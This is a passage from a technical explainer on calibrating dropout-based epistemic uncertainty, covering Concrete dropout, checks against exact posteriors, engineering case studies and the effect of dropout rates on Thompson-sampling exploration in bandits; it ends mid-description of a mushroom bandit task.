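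Scaling the epistemic and noise widths by separate factors can correct an epistemic estimate that is too large without also shrinking the noise. But the validation data can determine both factors only if the two widths vary differently between inputs. If the noise is constant and the dropout variance is nearly constant across inputs, as Djupskås and colleagues found, many pairs of factors give almost the same intervals. Even with better epistemic estimates, the data may do little to determine the split. On 17 real datasets, intervals that used only CLEAR's aleatoric component were on average just 3% wider than the combined ones.

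### What a fitted factor cannot repair

Multiplying the variance by a factor can correct its average size for inputs like those in the validation set, but not its relative size from one input to another. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) similarly object that standard corrections of class probabilities apply one transformation to all predictions. They point out that a good average calibration score can hide individual errors made with high confidence.

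A factor also becomes outdated as data accumulate, and held-out errors may not reveal this. Going from 100 to 10,000 ruler readings reduces the epistemic variance by 99% but the total variance by only about 1%, from 4.04 to 4.0004. If a fixed-rate dropout variance was correct after 100 readings, it would be about a hundred times too large after 10,000, and the errors on new readings would look almost the same as before.

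### Checks aimed at epistemic uncertainty

The most direct check uses a problem whose posterior is known, such as linear regression. There, the posterior variance of the prediction at an input x is xΣxᵀ, where Σ is the exact posterior covariance of the weights, from the formula that Le Folgoc and colleagues give.

One can generate data from this model, train a dropout network on them, and divide the reported variance by the exact variance at many inputs, including some far from the data. If the ratio is constant but not 1, only the size is wrong, but if it varies between inputs, the shape is wrong too. For a nonlinear problem, a Gaussian process or a long sampling run can provide the reference variance. A rate that passes this test may not suit a real task, because the matching rate differs between problems.

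A second check is to retrain the network on fresh samples of the same size and measure how much its mean predictions vary at each input. For the linear network with 3,200 targets and a noise standard deviation of 1, the mean predictions would have a variance of about 0.0003 across samples, while each network trained at a rate of 0.2 would give a variance of 0.05. Twenty samples estimate the variance with a typical error of 32%, which is more than precise enough to detect this discrepancy. If fresh data are unavailable, one can split 10,000 examples into ten separate sets and test the variance for training sets of 1,000 examples.

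Retraining doesn't measure the posterior exactly. The two agree for the ruler with a flat prior, but the variation between samples misses any error that all the networks share, such as the same wrong guess in a gap. It also includes the effect of random starting weights unless the researcher keeps those fixed.

To test for concentration, a researcher can train on nested datasets of, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples, each containing the previous one, and measure the reported variance on the same test inputs each time. For a model with a fixed number of unknowns, each doubling should eventually halve the variance, which gives a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, the slope from 100 to 400 images was −0.74. As a control, the researcher can train on copies of the smallest set. By Osband and colleagues' lemma, copies should leave the variance unchanged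 if weight decay stays fixed and training reaches the minimum, so any change suggests that one of those conditions was not met.

Azizi and colleagues ran a version of this check on house prices in Ames, Iowa. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric width in their intervals was 7.7 with all the training data, 14 with half and 250 with a fifth. The ratio should rise as the data shrinks, but the size of this rise is hard to interpret. If the epistemic width shrinks as 1/√n and the noise stays the same, cutting the data to a fifth should multiply the ratio by 2.2, but it went up by a factor of 32. The factor ratio selected for the fit with the least data was also 100, the largest value in the grid they describe, so the data did not determine it.

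A grid search could use the retraining check instead of the validation score, keeping the rate whose reported variance is closest to the variation between retrained networks. Testing ten rates with twenty samples each would take 200 training runs, and the chosen rate would apply only to that network and that amount of data.

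## Learning the rate during training

If each layer has its own dropout rate, the number of training runs in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the search must be repeated when the dataset grows. Gal and colleagues designed Concrete dropout to avoid both problems. It learns each layer's rate by gradient descent along with the weights, so a single training run produces both.

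### The objective

Training error alone can't choose the rate. Masks usually worsen the fit to the training data, so minimising that error would drive the rate to zero however few examples there were. The objective needs a term that favours higher rates, and Gal and colleagues take one from the variational reading of dropout. For one layer, the divergence of the approximate posterior from the prior is, up to a constant,

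(1 − p_d)ℓ²/2 × ‖M‖² − K H(p_d)

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights, K is the number of units that the mask covers, and

H(p_d) = −p_d log p_d − (1 − p_d) log(1 − p_d)

is the entropy of one mask entry, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The entropy is zero at rates of 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.69, at 0.5. At a fixed rate it is a constant, which is why ordinary dropout training can leave it out.

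The full loss is

average negative log-likelihood + (1/n) × (sum of the layers' divergences)

so each layer's entropy has a weight of K/n. With 1,000 units and 1,000 examples, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy part of the loss by 0.37. With 100,000 examples it lowers it by only 0.0037, and even a slightly worse fit would cancel the gain. Wide layers therefore push the learned rate towards 0.5, and more data push it towards 0. The slope of the entropy, log((1 − p_d)/p_d), grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so with finite data the learned rate can become tiny but should not reach zero exactly.

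### A mask that gradient descent can adjust

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in the rate. An on/off mask makes this difficult, because a small change either leaves an entry alone or flips it completely. A standard estimator can handle on/off masks, but Gal and colleagues found its estimates too noisy in early experiments. They replaced each mask entry with a smooth stand-in from the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name:

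d = sigmoid( (1/t) × [ log(p_d/(1 − p_d)) + log(u/(1 − u)) ] )

In this formula, u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a "temperature" of 0.1, and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When d is near 1, the unit is off. The software multiplies the unit's output by (1 − d)/(1 − p_d), where dividing by 1 − p_d is the usual rescaling.

The value of d exceeds one half when u is greater than 1 − p_d, which happens with probability p_d, as it should. If u = 0.89, an ordinary mask would keep the unit at a rate of 0.10 and drop it at 0.12. In the smooth version, d rises from 0.26 to 0.73, and this gradual change provides a usable gradient. Most entries are still nearly on or off. At a rate of 0.1, only about 4% of draws give a d between 0.1 and 0.9.

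### Gal's proof that the best rate falls to zero

In *Deep Insights*, Gal worked out the limit of unlimited data for linear regression. The model is Y = Xw plus noise of variance 1, with Q weights and a standard normal prior on each. Dropout keeps each weight at a trained value mᵢ with probability 1 − p_d and sets it to zero otherwise. The proof goes as follows:

1. Twice the negative variational objective is, up to a constant, ‖Y − (1 − p_d)Xm‖² + p_d(1 − p_d) mᵀ diag(XᵀX) m + (1 − p_d) mᵀm − 2Q H(p_d). The four terms are the error of the mean prediction, the variance that the masks add, weight decay and the entropy.
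2. For a given rate, the best weights are m = ((1 − p_d)XᵀX + p_d diag(XᵀX) + I)⁻¹ XᵀY.
3. Put these weights back into the objective, divide by n and let n grow. The weight decay and the entropy do not grow with the data, so they vanish. What remains is a − bᵀ(S + (p_d/(1 − p_d)) D)⁻¹ b, where a, b and S are the limits of YᵀY/n, XᵀY/n and XᵀX/n, and D is the diagonal of S.
4. Any positive rate enlarges the matrix in the brackets. Its inverse becomes smaller, the expression subtracts less, and the objective gets worse. The minimum is therefore at p_d = 0.

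The minimum is unique if every input has some variation around zero and b is not zero. If b is zero, the inputs have no linear relationship with the outcomes, and the weights shrink to zero whatever the rate. At a rate of zero, every pass is identical, so the approximate posterior collapses to a single point, as an exact posterior would.

Learning the rate improves on fixing it, since the variance under a fixed rate may never fall to zero. But the proof shows only what value the learned rate converges to. Osband and colleagues caution that learning the rate does not guarantee how fast the distribution converges, and an uncertainty estimate has to be right before then too.

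### Is the learned rate the matching rate?

The one-layer network with no input gives a way to check. It is a linear regression with K inputs that all equal 1, so Gal's objective applies to it directly. With a noise variance of 1 and the best weights in place, the objective becomes

constant − nȳ² × K(1 − p_d) / (K(1 − p_d) + p_d + 1/n) − 2K H(p_d)

Setting the derivative with respect to the rate to zero gives

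log((1 − p_d)/p_d) = (n + 1)ȳ² / (2(K(1 − p_d) + p_d + 1/n)²)

and for a wide network with plenty of data this is close to

log((1 − p_d)/p_d) ≈ nȳ² / (2K²(1 − p_d)²)

As the rate rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so the equation has exactly one solution. The table shows the result for 500 units and targets that average 10, alongside the exact posterior for comparison.

| Targets n | Learned rate | Matching rate | Reported / posterior variance |
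|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 320 | 0.45 | 0.015 | 52 |
| 3,200 | 0.25 | 0.0016 | 208 |
| 32,000 | 0.0016 | 0.00016 | 10.4 |
| 45,600 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |

The learned rate and the matching rate both fall to zero, but the matching rate falls in proportion to 1/n, while the learned rate hardly changes at first and then falls exponentially. The two are equal only where their curves cross. The reported variance is about 200 times too large at 3,200 targets, but by 100,000 it is about 24,000 times too small and effectively zero.

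A fixed rate of 0.2 would have done slightly better than the learned rate at 3,200 targets, where the fixed rate's variance is 160 times too large. With a noise standard deviation of 10, the right side of the equation is 100 times smaller and the learned rate is 0.49. The reported variance is then 6.2 times too large, compared with 1.6 times for the fixed rate.

The entropy term explains the mismatch. Suppose the approximate posterior for the unknown mean were a Gaussian with an adjustable variance v. With a flat prior, the part of the loss that depends on v would be nv/(2σ²) − ½ log v, which is smallest at v = σ²/n, exactly the posterior variance. A Gaussian's entropy depends on how widely it spreads over the possible answers, but a dropout mask's entropy depends only on how unpredictable the pattern of units is. At a rate of 0.5, the mask's entropy is the same however far dropping a unit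 moves the output, so balancing it against the fit need not produce the right spread.

These results are for a toy network with one unknown. The ratios do not carry over to a deep network, because each layer has its own rate and training can change the weights to widen or narrow the spread. Still, the calculation shows that optimising the variational objective perfectly, with the correct noise and prior, need not produce the right variance.

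### A straight line with known noise

Gal and colleagues tested Concrete dropout on data from y = 2x + 8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10 to 10,000 points, with three repeats of each run. The network also learned the noise level at each input. As the number of points increased, its estimate of the noise approached the true value of 1, while the epistemic uncertainty and the dropout rates fell.

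The network's epistemic standard deviation falls as data is added, but by much less than it would in linear regression. Linear regression on the same data has two unknowns, a slope and an intercept, so its average posterior variance at the training inputs is about 2/n. Its standard deviation would fall from about 0.45 with 10 points to 0.014 with 10,000, a factor of 32. In *Deep Insights*, the plot of the network's epistemic standard deviation has an axis that runs only from 0.6 to 1.1, so the network's value fell by less than half over the same increase in data.

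The comparison is rough because linear regression assumes that the function is a straight line. A network has to learn this from the data, so its exact posterior, which nobody computed, would be wider. Still, the average posterior variance of a Gaussian process at the training inputs equals σ²/n times the effective number of parameters. A standard deviation of 0.6 after 10,000 points would therefore require about 3,600 effective parameters, which is hard to believe for a smooth function of one input.

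The learned rates also differ between the thesis and the paper. In the thesis, the first layer's rate was near zero for every dataset, and the other rates ended between 0.1 and 0.2. In the paper, which describes the same network and data, all the rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. For fixed weights and a single dropout layer, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the variance by six. If two runs of one experiment can differ this much, the learned rate depends on details of the training as well as on the data.

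### Benchmarks

Gal and colleagues compared Concrete dropout with hand-tuned dropout and a two-layer deep Gaussian process on nine small public regression datasets. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 would mean it came first every time.

| Method | Rank by test log-likelihood | Rank by typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Gaussian process | 1.44 | 2.33 |
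| Concrete dropout, noise refitted at the end | 2.44 | 3.00 |
| Hand-tuned dropout | 2.56 | 2.67 |
| Concrete dropout | 3.56 | 2.00 |

The two Concrete versions have identical errors on every dataset, so their ranks of 2.00 and 3.00 must differ only because of tie-breaking. Averaging the tied ranks would give each 2.50, slightly ahead of hand-tuned dropout.

The difference in log-likelihood is more informative. Both versions of Concrete dropout have the same weights and dropout rates, but one has a better estimate of the noise. On the energy-efficiency data, refitting the noise raised the log-likelihood from −2.30 to −0.84, compared with −1.48 for hand-tuned dropout. Even with the refitted noise, Concrete dropout beat hand-tuned dropout on only four of the nine datasets. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that learning the rate reduces accuracy only slightly, but the noise term affects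 the log-likelihood too much to determine from it whether the epistemic variance improved.

Concrete dropout reached 98.6% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits, the same as hand-tuned dropout. The rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in the later layers changed little. Gal and colleagues also found that rates outside the first layer rose with the width of the network, which they attribute to greater epistemic uncertainty in larger models. But the factor K in the objective would raise the rates anyway, so the rise is not independent evidence about uncertainty.

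The largest test used CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The score was the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. A large convolutional network scored 65.8 without dropout, 67.2 with MC dropout at a hand-tuned rate of 0.2, and 67.4 with Concrete dropout. Concrete dropout also gave better calibrated class probabilities. Starting rates between 0.05 and 0.5 led to similar final rates, which suggests that training found a stable solution. The main gain was time, since tuning the rate by hand requires repeated training runs and a model of this size takes days to train.

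Some choices remained manual in these tests. For the regression problems and MNIST, Gal and colleagues used validation data to set the prior length-scale ℓ. For CamVid, they set the weight on the entropy to 0.01 times the number of training images and pixels, which differs from the weight in the derivation. In their reinforcement-learning test, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the dropout rates fell as the agent collected data.

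### Learned rates in engineering simulations

Engineers who use Concrete dropout often simplify its objective. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* applied Concrete dropout to a network that predicts how a steel bumper beam deforms in a collision. The network had 25 dropout layers, each with a starting rate of 0.10, and was trained on 85 simulations. After training, the rates ranged from 0.078 to 0.143. On five held-out simulations, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction contained the true displacement at all 101 time steps. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks had smaller errors, but its bands contained the true displacement only 42% of the time.

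The study describes these uncertainty estimates as hyperparameter-free, but it multiplies the entropy by a fixed 0.001, with no factor for the width of a layer or the amount of data. If someone trained on ten times as many simulations with the same setting, the mechanism meant to lower the rate would be missing. The rates also stayed close to their starting values. They had settled by about epoch 150 of 200, but the training schedule was gradually reducing the step size to zero, which would make any quantity settle. Repeating the run from rates of 0.01 and 0.4 would show how much the starting value affected the result. Full coverage on five simulations, measured at one point on the beam, could also mean that the bands are too wide.

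A larger study had the opposite result on two of its three datasets. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) used Concrete dropout to predict airflow over cars, airflow around wing sections, and the deformation of a car body in a crash. They divided each error by the reported standard deviation and took the root mean square, which should be 1 if the spread accounts for the errors.

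| Dataset | Root mean square of error / reported s.d. |
|---|---|
| Airflow over cars | 4.27 |
| Car-body crash | 3.92 |
| Airflow around wing sections | 1.18 |

The simulations have no random noise, so noise can't explain errors four times as large as the spread. Part of the error may come from features of the flow that the network could not reproduce with any weights, which an epistemic variance would not include. The spread did match the errors for wing sections, but the network fitted them poorly, with an average error more than twice that of a network without dropout.

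Tangsali and colleagues gave the entropy a fixed weight of 0.0001, again without K or n. This is a tenth of the weight in the bumper study, but the two losses are on different scales and many other details differ. In the crash model, the learned rates were still changing when the researchers stopped training. They kept the network from epoch 30 of 200 because it had the lowest validation error, and they point out that accurate predictions do not imply converged rates. Gal's proof and the calculation for the toy network both assume that the rates have converged.

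Learning the rate also leaves it the same for every input. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, object that Concrete dropout describes uncertainty with one rate per layer rather than a distribution for each weight. In the crash tests of Tangsali and colleagues, two designs rebounded strongly after the impact. The Concrete network's errors were 1.77 times as large on these two designs as on the other five, but its reported uncertainty was 0.89 times as large. Gal and colleagues mention an earlier method that predicts the rates from the input, but they consider it impractical for large models because it adds a second network.

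### Other ways to learn a rate

Variational Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and a learned variance α. The noise has the same variance as a rescaled on/off mask with dropout rate p_d when α = p_d/(1 − p_d). Gal and colleagues report that the method underperforms in practice, and that users have to cap α at 1, equivalent to a dropout rate of 0.5, because the approximation to the method's penalty breaks down above 1.

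In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found a deeper problem with the method's prior, which treats every order of magnitude of a weight as equally plausible. The prior therefore puts infinite probability near zero and cannot add up to 1. Some such priors still lead to a proper posterior, but they proved that this one generally does not for standard networks. The learned noise may still be useful, but there is no exact posterior variance for it to match.

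Another method, called LBD, keeps the on/off masks and uses a less noisy estimate of the gradient. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation*, avoid gradients for the rate altogether. Their method works like a thermostat. After each pass through the data it measures the gap between the validation loss and the training loss, which is a sign of overfitting, and sets

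p_d = 1 − exp(−u)

where u is a constant times the gap, plus a small contribution from past gaps. If u is negative, the rate is zero.

Theobald and colleagues measured the share of predictions on cat and dog photographs that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. A prediction counted as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the test set average. Their method and Concrete dropout both scored about 76%, compared with 71% for MC dropout at a fixed rate. Doubling every uncertainty would not change this score, so the score does not test the size of the estimates.

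One advantage of the thermostat is that its rate would fall as 1/n in the toy problem, as the matching rate does, because the expected gap between training and validation loss for a single unknown mean is 2σ²/n. But the user chooses the constant that converts the gap into a rate, and that constant sets the size of the variance. The gap is also hard to measure. With 3,200 training targets, 800 validation targets and a noise variance of 1, it would be about 0.0006 on average, while chance alone would move it by about 0.06. Large networks overfit more, so their gaps are easier to detect.

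### Does the rate belong to the approximation or to the model?

The case for learning the rate from the variational objective rests on an identity:

log evidence = variational objective + divergence of q from the posterior

The evidence is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior. If the dropout rate belongs only to the approximation q, changing it does not change the evidence or the posterior, so raising the objective must bring q closer to the posterior. If the rate is part of the model, changing it changes both the evidence and the posterior, so the objective might rise because the approximation improved or only because the model changed.

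Gal raised this question in *Deep Insights* after the grid search in which the objective and the test score disagreed at one noise setting. The chapter offers four possible explanations:

1. There were too few data for the size of the network, which the run on a much larger dataset supports.
2. The prior was a poor one for the problem.
3. The terms that involve the rate were wrong. The derivation only requires the objective to have the right slope with respect to the weights, so its dependence on the rate could be different.
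4. The rate is a parameter of the model and not of the approximation.

Gal supports the fourth explanation with a theoretical argument based on a "spike and slab" prior, under which each row of weights is exactly zero with probability f and otherwise comes from a Gaussian. The best approximate posterior closely resembles dropout, but the probability of dropping a row depends on f and the size of the row's weights, so it cannot be adjusted separately, and changing f changes the model.

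Hron and colleagues showed that the identity does not strictly hold for dropout. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any finite set of weight settings, but dropout puts all its probability on such a set, so the divergence is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had dealt with this by adding a little noise to the weights, and Gal, in his thesis, by rounding them to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same objective as the noise or the grid spacing shrinks, once one subtracts a constant that grows without limit.

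That constant is the same for every dropout rate, so the result gives the entropy term a firmer basis and partly answers Gal's third explanation. But the new objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence. Hron and colleagues warn that tuning the prior with this objective could favour priors under which the approximation happens to work well. Their warning is about the prior, so it applies to the dropout rate only if the rate is part of the model.

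Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that the masks add a prior to the original model, and that the data never update this prior. Their example is a linear model with ten weights, for which dropout allows only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. The true function was not among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero, and the divergence of the exact posterior from the dropout distribution was infinite. For several Gaussian approximations, the divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2. A thousand draws from the exact posterior would also give an infinite divergence, so this test can't show whether dropout's mean and variance are wrong.

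Concrete dropout partly answers this criticism by fitting the mask probabilities to the data, but it introduces a prior of its own. Up to a constant, −K H(p_d) is the penalty for departing from a prior belief that each unit is off with probability 0.5. A prior probability of 0.01 would give a different penalty, and the toy network with 3,200 targets would then learn a rate of about 0.005. Its reported variance would be 3.4 times too large instead of 208 times. The data do not determine the prior probability, and the usual form of Concrete dropout implicitly sets it to 0.5.

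In the same network, each weight is 0.04 at a dropout rate of 0.5, so about 250 of the 500 units have to be on to produce an output of 10. The 3,200 targets don't determine which 250, but they do determine the number of active units to within about half a unit. An exact posterior over the masks would therefore correlate the mask entries so that their total hardly varied. Dropout draws the entries independently, which gives the total a standard deviation of 11. Learning a better probability for each unit can't correlate the entries, because they are still drawn independently.

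What it means to tune the dropout rate to the true epistemic uncertainty depends on whether the rate is part of the approximation or part of the model. If it is part of the approximation, a given network, prior and dataset have one reference posterior, so the matching rate is well defined, and a long sampling run could test whether Concrete dropout finds it. If it is part of the model, each rate has its own exact posterior, and researchers have to justify their choice of rate, as they would a prior variance, before they have a true epistemic uncertainty to compare with. Held-out data can help them choose between such models, but the spread across independent masks would still not be the chosen model's posterior.

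## What a wrong rate does to an agent that explores

An agent, a program that chooses actions and learns from their results, has to decide how often to try options it has little data on. The simplest version of this problem is the two-armed bandit. At each step the agent pulls one of two arms, like the levers of two slot machines, and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Each arm has a fixed, unknown probability of giving a 1, and each pull gives information only about that arm. An agent that always picks the arm with the better record can drop the better arm for good after a few unlucky pulls, while one that keeps trying both equally often goes on losing rewards long after it has enough evidence to choose.

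Both mistakes add to regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not taking the best action every time. If two arms have success rates of 0.50 and 0.55, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.05 to the expected regret.

Thompson sampling is a simple rule for balancing the two. At each step, the agent:

1. Draws one model at random from the posterior.
2. Takes the action that would be best if that model were true.
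3. Observes the reward and updates the posterior.

The agent therefore picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. It explores less as the posterior narrows. Suppose the two arms have observed success rates of 0.50 and 0.55. After 100 pulls of each arm, Thompson sampling picks the worse one about 24% of the time. This falls to 1.2% after 1,000 pulls of each, and to less than one in a trillion after 10,000.

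Dropout makes the first step easy to compute, because one forward pass with a random mask can stand in for a draw from the posterior. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) uses dropout this way to choose actions with a language model, and notes that this needs no extra computation or memory. But at a fixed dropout rate, the spread across masks need not shrink as evidence accumulates, so exploration may never decrease.

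### Regret that grows in proportion to time

Osband and colleagues prove this for a bandit whose arms pay with probabilities ½ and ½ + ε. In their Lemma 4, the agent estimates each arm with a linear dropout network of K units, at a fixed dropout rate and weight decay. Its expected regret grows at least in proportion to the number of steps T. The proof is short:

1. In any pass, all K units of the better arm are off with probability p_d^K.
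2. The better arm's estimate is then zero. Rewards are never negative, so the other arm's estimate is at least zero, and the agent picks the worse arm at least half the time if it breaks ties at random.
3. Each such pick costs ε, so the expected regret after T steps is at least (ε p_d^K / 2) × T.

The bound does not depend on the agent's observations, so more data cannot lower it. It also does not depend on the size of the weights, so reducing weight decay as data arrive would not help.

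The paper writes the bound with p^d, where d is the number of units. Its masks keep a unit with probability p, so p^d is the probability that all the units are on. The proof requires the probability that they are all off, which is (1 − p)^d, or p_d^K in the notation used here. The two probabilities are equal at a dropout rate of 0.5, and the regret is linear in T at any rate strictly between 0 and 1.

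With 100 units, a rate of 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound on regret is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ after 100,000 steps. Osband and colleagues call the bound very conservative, because the worse arm can win a comparison even when some of the better arm's units are on.

Suppose an agent has already learned that its two arms have success rates of 0.50 and 0.55. With 100 units per arm and a dropout rate of 0.5, the formulas for the one-layer network give outputs with means of 0.495 and 0.545 and standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.054. The difference between the outputs has a mean of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so the worse arm has the higher output in about 25% of draws. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.0125 rewards per step, or about 1,250 in 100,000 steps.

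A classic result of the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins gives a standard for comparison. For any agent that does well on all bandits of this kind, the leading term of the best achievable regret is

0.05 × ln T / D, where D = ½ ln(0.50/0.55) + ½ ln(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.00503

D measures how much evidence one pull of the worse arm gives, on average, that its success rate is not 0.55. The leading term is about 115 at 100,000 steps, and ten times as many steps add 23. It describes the long run, so a good agent's regret at any particular step can differ from it. The next table compares the leading term with dropout at four rates, still assuming that the agent has learned both success rates.

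| Dropout rate | Picks of the worse arm | Regret, 100,000 steps | Regret, 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 450 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 110 | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 13 | 130 |
| Best achievable, leading term | | 115 | 137 |

The lowest rate looks best only because of that assumption. For an arm that succeeds half the time, the posterior standard deviation after n pulls is about 0.5/√n. The spread of a 100-unit network matches this after about 100 pulls at a dropout rate of 0.5, and after about 1,900 pulls at a rate of 0.05. Until then the network's spread is too narrow, so an agent with the lower rate is more likely to settle on the worse arm before learning both success rates. After 50,000 pulls, the spread at a rate of 0.5 is 22 times too wide.

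The loss also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the decision problem, but it raises the learned means to 1.50 and 1.55 and roughly triples the dropout spread. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the agent would then pick the worse arm 41% of the time.

How much the agent explores also depends on whether the two arms share a mask. If the agent applied the same mask to both networks, each with equal weights, their outputs would rise and fall together, and the agent would always choose the arm with the higher mean. It would never explore, although the reported variance of each arm would be the same as before. The separate variances of the actions therefore do not determine how much an agent explores.

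### An arm that starts with a failure

The same agent can also explore far too little. If an arm's only reward so far is 0, training sets all the weights of its network to zero, so its estimate has mean 0 and variance 0 at any dropout rate. If the other arm has given a reward even once, its estimate is positive unless all of its units are off, which at a rate of 0.5 happens about once in 10³⁰ passes. The agent will therefore practically never try the first arm again.

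Suppose the agent starts by pulling each arm once. The better arm gives no reward with probability 0.45 and the worse one gives a reward with probability 0.50, so the agent abandons the better arm immediately with probability 0.225. If neither arm gives a reward, the agent chooses at random until one does, then abandons the other. Including these cases, it abandons the better arm about a third of the time. When it does, it misses about 5,000 rewards in 100,000 steps, four times as many as it misses by exploring too much at a rate of 0.5.

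An agent that sampled from a posterior would still sometimes try the failed arm. If all success rates are equally plausible at the start, and one arm has failed once while the other has succeeded once, Thompson sampling picks the failed arm one time in six.

Forcing the agent to make more pulls at the start partly fixes this. With three pulls of each arm, the chance of losing the better one falls from 33% to about 9%. This works less well when rewards are rare, because an arm that gives a reward 1% of the time has a 37% chance of giving none in its first 100 pulls.

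These figures apply to a fully trained linear network without an offset. A nonlinear network, or one that has not finished training, may keep some spread after a reward of zero, but that spread would come from its starting weights or from what it learned about other actions.

### Random prior functions

The bootstrap has the same problem with an arm that has never given a reward, because every resample of a list of zeros is also a list of zeros. Osband and colleagues fix this by giving each network in the ensemble a random prior function, which is a second network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits that ensemble member's version of the data. The sums agree where there are plenty of data, but their predictions differ where there are none, because each sum keeps much of its own random function there.

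For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure can produce exact draws from the posterior. The case of one unknown mean shows why. Draw a value θ₀ from a prior with mean zero and variance v, and add fresh noise of variance σ² to each of the n observations, so that their average becomes ȳ + e, where e has variance σ²/n. Then choose the θ that minimises

n(ȳ + e − θ)² + (σ²/v)(θ − θ₀)²

The solution is an average of ȳ + e and θ₀ with weights n/σ² and 1/v. Over many repetitions its variance is

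(n/σ² + 1/v) / (n/σ² + 1/v)² = 1/(n/σ² + 1/v)

which is the posterior variance. If v = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the standard deviation after a single reward of 0 is 0.45, whereas dropout gives zero. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and the user still has to choose the scale of the prior.

Osband and colleagues tested these ensembles on a task that is almost impossible to solve by random exploration. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step. One of its two actions also moves it left and the other moves it right, but the action for each direction varies at random from cell to cell. Moving right gives a reward of −0.01/N, except at the right-hand edge, where the reward is 1. Only a policy that moves right every time gets a positive total reward, which is 0.99. An agent that cannot plan its exploration over many steps needs on the order of 2^N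 attempts, or about a million for N = 20.

They tuned the dropout agent's rate and compared drawing a new mask at every step with drawing one per attempt, allowing up to 50,000 attempts per run. They chose a dropout rate of 0.9 with a new mask at every step, but the agent still did not scale to large grids. The ensemble of 20 networks with random prior functions scaled in tests with N up to 60, and its learning time grew roughly as N³.

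A wrong dropout rate can't fully explain dropout's failure, because ensembles without prior functions also failed on large grids. Until an agent first reaches the right-hand edge, it receives only zero or slightly negative rewards. A network that fits these rewards has outputs close to zero, and their spread under dropout is probably small whatever the dropout rate. Drawing a new mask at every step also makes it hard for the agent to follow a plan of N moves to the right.

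Tasks with several steps pose a further problem that tuning the rate would not solve. Suppose one state always leads to another without any reward in between. The value of the first state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there, is then exactly as uncertain as the value of the second. Call the estimates of these values X and Y, with means μ and μ_Y and variances s² and s_Y². Many methods train X by minimising its squared distance from independent draws of Y, which is on average

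(μ − μ_Y)² + s² + s_Y²

This is smallest when s = 0, so training removes all uncertainty about the first state, however uncertain the second one is. Osband and colleagues prove this as Lemma 2 and point out that it happens even if the method can represent the correct posterior.

Researchers are still studying approximate posteriors for exploration. *EVaDE* (2025) is about variational Thompson sampling for agents that learn a model of their environment. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach to the random value estimates that drive exploration.

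### Agents that learn the rate

The conclusion of Lemma 4 does not apply to a learned rate, because the chance that all the units are off shrinks as the rate falls. Gal and colleagues developed Concrete dropout partly to improve exploration. In earlier work, Thompson sampling at a fixed rate had led to too little exploitation. A grid search is impossible when the agent's data keep growing, because testing each new rate would mean restarting the agent.

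"Concrete Dropout" tests its method on an agent that applies force to a cart to balance a pendulum hanging from it. The agent uses a dropout network to predict how the cart and pendulum will move. An earlier version of the agent had a fixed rate of 0.1, which its developers had found with a grid search over several episodes. With concrete dropout, the agent matched the earlier version's cumulative reward of 16.5 over 25 time steps. As the agent collected data, the epistemic uncertainty fell for all four predicted quantities: the cart's position and velocity, and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

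Because the reward was equal, learning the rate removed the need to search for one but did not improve the agent's decisions. The task may not depend much on the size of the uncertainty, at least near a well-chosen rate. The uncertainty fell, as it should, but Gal and colleagues did not compare it with a reference posterior, so it may have fallen too slowly or too fast.

Osband and colleagues used a version of the cart task in which exploration matters more. The pendulum starts hanging down, the agent earns rewards only while the pendulum is upright, balanced and centred, and moving the cart reduces its reward by 0.1. Only the ensemble with random prior functions ever earned a positive reward, but the comparison did not include dropout.

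Collier and Urdiales Llorens (2018), in *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, found a clear advantage for a learned rate. They worked at HubSpot, a marketing software company, on problems such as choosing when to send an email. In a contextual bandit like this one, the agent sees some information, such as the sender's time zone, before each choice. They tested networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on two artificial tasks:

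- In the mushroom task, the agent sees a mushroom's features and decides whether to eat it. It earns 1 for eating an edible one, 0 for eating a poisonous one, and 1 with probability 0.5 for declining.
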